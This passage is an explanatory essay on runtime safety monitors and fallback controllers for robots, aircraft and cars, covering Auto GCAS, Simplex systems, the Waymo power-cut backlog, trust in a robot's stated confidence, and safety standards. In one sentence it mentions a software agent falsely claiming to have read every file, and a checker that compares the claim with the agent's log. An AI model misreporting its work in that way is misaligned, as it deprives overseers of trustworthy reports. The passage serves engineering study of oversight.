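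The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS, a system that predicts collisions with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert, without relying on the incapacitated pilot to assess anything.

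This is good evidence for the objection. The safeguard doesn't need an estimate from the controller it limits, and Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the safeguard doesn't become harder as the controller grows more complex. With this safeguard, an overconfident neural network could steer the soup robot without driving it into a wall.

### What the switch has to get right

The formula for the wall includes the robot's braking rate, which depends on the robot's condition. Suppose worn brakes now slow the robot at only 1 m/s². It needs 60 cm to stop, but the switch still allows only 35 cm. After the delay, the robot starts braking with 25 cm left and hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. The switch worked as its designers intended, but its estimate of the braking rate was too high. A distance sensor that reads 25 cm too long would be worse, because even with good brakes the robot would hit the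 wall at its full 1 m/s, before braking started.

Sha's guarantee requires the simple controller to work despite all the faults "under the fault model", meaning only those the designers allowed for. The simple controller must also run on time, and the complex software must be unable to corrupt it or the switch.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an inaccurate model matters. A wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path, as it might on a pavement. The simple controller was a path-following program with a slower and a faster version. Before the robot drove, the team calculated the states from which each version could recover.

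In a simulation that used the same equations as those calculations, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The switch looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from its path in 4,000 runs. With the same look-ahead, injected faults took the real robot as far as 11.44 m from its path. The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits.

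The remedy was to switch earlier. With a look-ahead of 10 steps, the robot still broke the 1 m limit in three of 43 interventions when it could use both versions of the simple controller. With 15 steps, it stayed within 0.69 m in all 70 interventions. If the interventions were independent, 70 without a violation would still be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 4%. The team also chose the look-ahead by testing this robot in its current condition, so 15 steps might not be enough after a year of tyre wear.

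Damage during a journey can make the recovery region wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's actual motion departs from the model. If the difference is too large, the simple controller takes over, even if the machine is far from its limits, and partly cancels the disturbance. In 5,000 simulated flights in which an aircraft's behaviour suddenly changed, the monitor detected the change within 0.2 seconds 99.9% of the time.

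All those flights had the same kind of failure, at different times and from different starting states. The proof also assumes that engineers know the largest effect any damage can have, and that no sensor or actuator fails. The soup robot's chafed cable violates that last assumption, so RSimplex's guarantee doesn't cover it.

Auto GCAS deals with such faults by checking the equipment it depends on. If the navigation system misreported which way was up, the safeguard could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It is therefore required not to act when a supporting subsystem has failed. Hobbs and colleagues list its priorities, in order, as doing no harm, not interfering with the pilot, and preventing collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a safeguard can itself cause a crash, much as MCAS did on Lion Air 610.

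These checks can be wrong. A false alarm about the navigation system would leave an unconscious pilot without protection. A missed fault could lead to a needless manoeuvre, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. A second checker to monitor the first could also be wrong. In practice, engineers stop adding checkers when the remaining part is simple enough to verify and has enough redundancy for them to accept the risk.

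With a good safeguard, a complex controller can misjudge its own capability without causing the accidents that the safeguard covers. But some part of the machine still needs accurate information about the machine's condition. It helps to have a small program monitor that condition, because engineers can examine a few hundred lines of code and three sensors far more thoroughly than a network with billions of parameters.

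The safeguard also covers only limits that somebody can define and measure. It is easy to define a safe distance from a wall, but much harder to define the point beyond which a confused robot can no longer give the old man the right medicine. Software agents have the same difficulty. A checker can compare an agent's log with its claim to have read every file, but it may not be able to tell reliably whether a bug fix is correct. If the agent has already sent a customer the wrong refund, no simple controller can undo the mistake.

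A safe robot may still be useless. If its complex controller is often wrong, the simple one will be in charge for much of the day, and the robot will deliver the soup late or not at all.

### Choosing what to do instead

The simple controller in a Simplex system carries out a fallback, which engineers chose in advance. The main options make different demands on a machine that may already be faulty:

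| Fallback | What the soup robot does | What has to work | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stands still with the pot | Brakes, and a place where standing still is safe | In a doorway during a fire |
| Slow down | Crosses the kitchen at half speed | Steering and sensing at short range | When the fault has nothing to do with speed |
| Reduce function | Carries bread but no soup | A correct diagnosis of what still works | When the fault is somewhere else |
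| Hand over | Lets a nurse steer it remotely | The connection, and a person with time to react | When the nurse is busy |
| Ask | Keeps control but waits for the nurse to confirm the weight | A person who has better information | When many robots ask at once |

Slowing down helps more than one might expect because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose fog cuts a car's view to 40 m. If the car takes half a second to react and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², it can travel at up to about 64 km/h and still stop within that distance. But to choose that speed, the car must detect that it can see only 40 m, and this is the self-assessment most likely to be wrong in fog.

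When a machine has reason to doubt an estimate, a sensible fallback is an action that doesn't depend on it. Such an action can be hard to find. Many robots use a wrist sensor to detect when a pot has touched the table, so if the soup robot has reason to doubt that sensor, it may not be able to put the pot down in the usual way. It may have to lower the pot slowly, guided by a camera, or hold it still until someone takes it.

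For cars, the usual fallback is a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Koopman points out that the risk need not actually be minimal, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope. A car stopped in a tunnel may satisfy the definition. The definition also doesn't address whether the car reaches its stop safely. A car that has pulled over to the kerb may satisfy it, but the Cruise car dragged a woman while trying to pull over.

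An aeroplane can't make itself safe by stopping in mid-air, because its wings need moving air to hold it up. Hobbs and colleagues suggest fallbacks that can be repeated safely, such as flying in a circle clear of obstacles or, for a spacecraft, staying in a safe orbit. A circling aircraft is safe only until its fuel runs out, so the fallback gives it more time to land, but it still has to land.

A balancing humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly make small corrections. If these corrections stop while its legs stay rigid and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above its ankles, a lean of one degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. If its knees go limp, it collapses sooner. A heavy robot that falls on someone is more dangerous than one that keeps standing with a faulty arm.

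This conflicts with the way factories have traditionally stopped machines. IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machinery, distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping with the power left on. An immediate cut suits a saw, but a humanoid robot would do better to kneel or sit first, which requires working legs, a working sense of balance and a clear patch of floor. If it lacks one of these, it may have only about a second to choose which way to fall.

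Handing over to a person also takes time. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency stop. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 m in that time, so it has to keep driving safely for 10 seconds after judging that it shouldn't continue. In the crashes that led to the Tesla investigation, by contrast, the car warned the driver just before impact or not at all.

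### When too many machines ask at once

Asking a person looks like the safest fallback because the machine does nothing risky while it waits. The decision rule gives asking a penalty c, which has so far been constant. In a large fleet, c rises when many machines need help for the same reason.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes part of the problem to requests for human help. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is making the safest choice. The cars crossed more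 than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service and had the cars pull over and park.

A queue can grow quickly even when demand only slightly exceeds capacity. Suppose a remote centre can answer 10 requests a minute and receives 12. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait six minutes for an answer that takes a person a few seconds to give. On an ordinary day, with eight requests a minute, the same centre would have almost no queue.

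Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Remote staff might then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Even a car that has the correct answer can't act on it while another car is waiting in front of it.

As waiting becomes more harmful, the decision rule favours going ahead at a lower chance of success. In the hot-soup example, raising c from 1 to 6 lowers the threshold for setting off from about 0.90 to 0.67. The robot will then spill more soup, and the soup will be just as hot. A better remedy is to reduce the need for requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. It said it was now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That information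 provides a good explanation for a car detecting no light at a junction, other than a faulty camera or an unusual crossing.

Waymo's account doesn't show whether the cars were underconfident. They crossed 7,000 dark signals, which suggests that they could usually manage, but Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings followed a confirmation, how often staff overruled the car, or how long the delays were. If staff nearly always approved the car's plan, the checks did little but delay the cars, but if staff often corrected it, removing the checks could cause crashes in the next power cut.

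### How people use a robot's stated confidence

A robot can also give its estimate to a person before it starts and let that person decide. This helps only if people rely on the robot more when the estimate is high and less when it is low.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested this online with 155 people. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The map showed only what was near the robot or already explored. The task failed if the robot hit a crater, and debris could knock it off course when it was driving itself. At any time, the participant could steer by hand, let the robot drive or give up.

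Before some of each participant's tasks, but not all, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, the report came from 100 simulated attempts at the task, scored with the outcome-assessment method that Israelsen and colleagues describe. For the other group, the program picked a report at random. Separately, some participants had a robot that drove well and others had one that made random moves about half the time.

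The bonus payments gave people a reason to think about when to rely on the robot. People started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for giving up, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Letting the robot drive was therefore better than giving up only if its chance of success was above 40%. Steering by hand for 30 moves left 2 points, the same as giving up.

People failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none, but the effect was modest. Conlon and colleagues give its size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), but their test statistic for 904 tasks implies about 0.15. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. People gave up more often when they had a report, which may explain part of the drop in failures. Giving up on a hopeless task is a good decision,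 but the robot still doesn't reach its goal.

Conlon and colleagues also compared informed reports only with no report, not with random reports, so some of the benefit could have come from any message that made people more careful. To show that accuracy matters, they would need to show that informed reports led to fewer failures than random ones. Even that would not show how an overconfident robot affects its users. Random reports can overstate or understate the robot's ability, and people may soon learn to ignore them. A robot that always reports "very good" could do more damage, because its users get no hint of which tasks to refuse.

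Informed reports hardly changed how much people said they trusted the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. The quality of the driving had a much larger effect, about one standard deviation on both ratings.

Higher trust would be the wrong goal anyway. A good report should lower trust before a hard task and raise it before an easy one, so the average might not change. Conlon and colleagues therefore also propose measuring who does the driving:

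$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{\text{robot's moves}-\text{person's moves}}{\text{robot's moves}+\text{person's moves}}$$

If the robot makes 24 of 30 moves, the figure is 0.6. If people use the reports well, it should be higher when the robot is justifiably confident. The team concludes that the reports brought people's trust into line with the robot's ability. This is promising, but the task took place on an on-screen grid, where hitting a crater loses a few points. A nurse who has worked with one robot for a year and is looking after six other patients may respond quite differently.

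According to Hobbs and colleagues, test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more once they knew it was 98% reliable. Users might likewise trust a robot's stated confidence more if they could see how often its past estimates had been right.

### What standards and laws require

Some rules already oblige manufacturers to make machines check themselves. The oldest of these deal with faulty parts. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 13849-1, for machinery controls, both express diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a system's own tests detect, as a ratio of failure rates:

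$$DC=\frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_D}$$

Here λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures, and λ_DD is the rate of those that the tests detect. Suppose a robot's safety circuit has one dangerous fault per million hours. With 90% coverage, the tests miss one dangerous fault per ten million hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year would have about 50 dangerous faults a year, and the tests would miss about five of them. ISO 13849-1 classes 90% coverage as medium and 99% as high. At 99%, the tests would miss about one fault every two years.

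These rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Engineers can estimate them because thousands of identical relays have failed before. For design mistakes, the standards instead require careful methods of development and testing. A neural network that mistakes a person for a coat stand fits neither category well, because its hardware is sound and its developers may have followed their process exactly. A machine can therefore have 99% diagnostic coverage and still be badly overconfident.

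ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the system's performance or specification isn't good enough for the situation. Low sun shining into a working camera is a typical example, and Koopman puts the Cruise crash in the same category. Manufacturers look for situations that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from known ones, and test to find others. But manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable remaining risk, and testing can't prove that they have found every dangerous situation.

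UN Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring self-assessment. The car must run self-checks to detect failures and to confirm its performance at all times. The regulation's example is a check that, since starting, the car has at least once detected an object as far away as the manufacturer's declared range. This is a good test because it measures what the sensors achieve, so a car with a dirty lens would fail. But a car that passes in clear air at noon may drive into glare an hour later. The regulation also requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the detection range, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver, but it leaves the manufacturer to work out how the car will recognise those conditions.

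The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, extends this kind of duty to many robots. Control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour must not take a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. Autonomous mobile machines must warn a human supervisor of unforeseen or dangerous situations, including imminent ones. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions. Safety components that use self-evolving machine learning need an outside assessment before sale.

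The duty to warn of unforeseen situations is hard to meet for a machine that doesn't detect when it lacks knowledge, such as the soup robot with its chafed cable. The word "self-evolving" also doesn't fit many learned systems well. It clearly describes a robot that keeps learning in someone's kitchen, but less clearly a network whose training ended before sale, which can be just as overconfident.

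None of these rules sets a maximum calibration error or a minimum AUC, or requires testing on kinds of failure that were missing from the training data. Newer guidance, including ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, deals with learned systems directly, but it mainly describes how a manufacturer should build and support its safety case. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct software faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels.

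A regulator could adapt diagnostic coverage to learned systems by asking how often a system makes dangerous mistakes and what share of them its monitor catches in time to act. Suppose a network makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 90% of them. That leaves one uncaught mistake per 10,000 hours, which is 1,000 times the rate of undetected faults in the safety circuit above. The figure would be harder to establish than the one for relays because it changes with the weather, the building and the people in it. To show with 95% confidence that uncaught mistakes were as rare as those hardware faults, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of representative operation without an uncaught mistake, and could have to start again after a software update.
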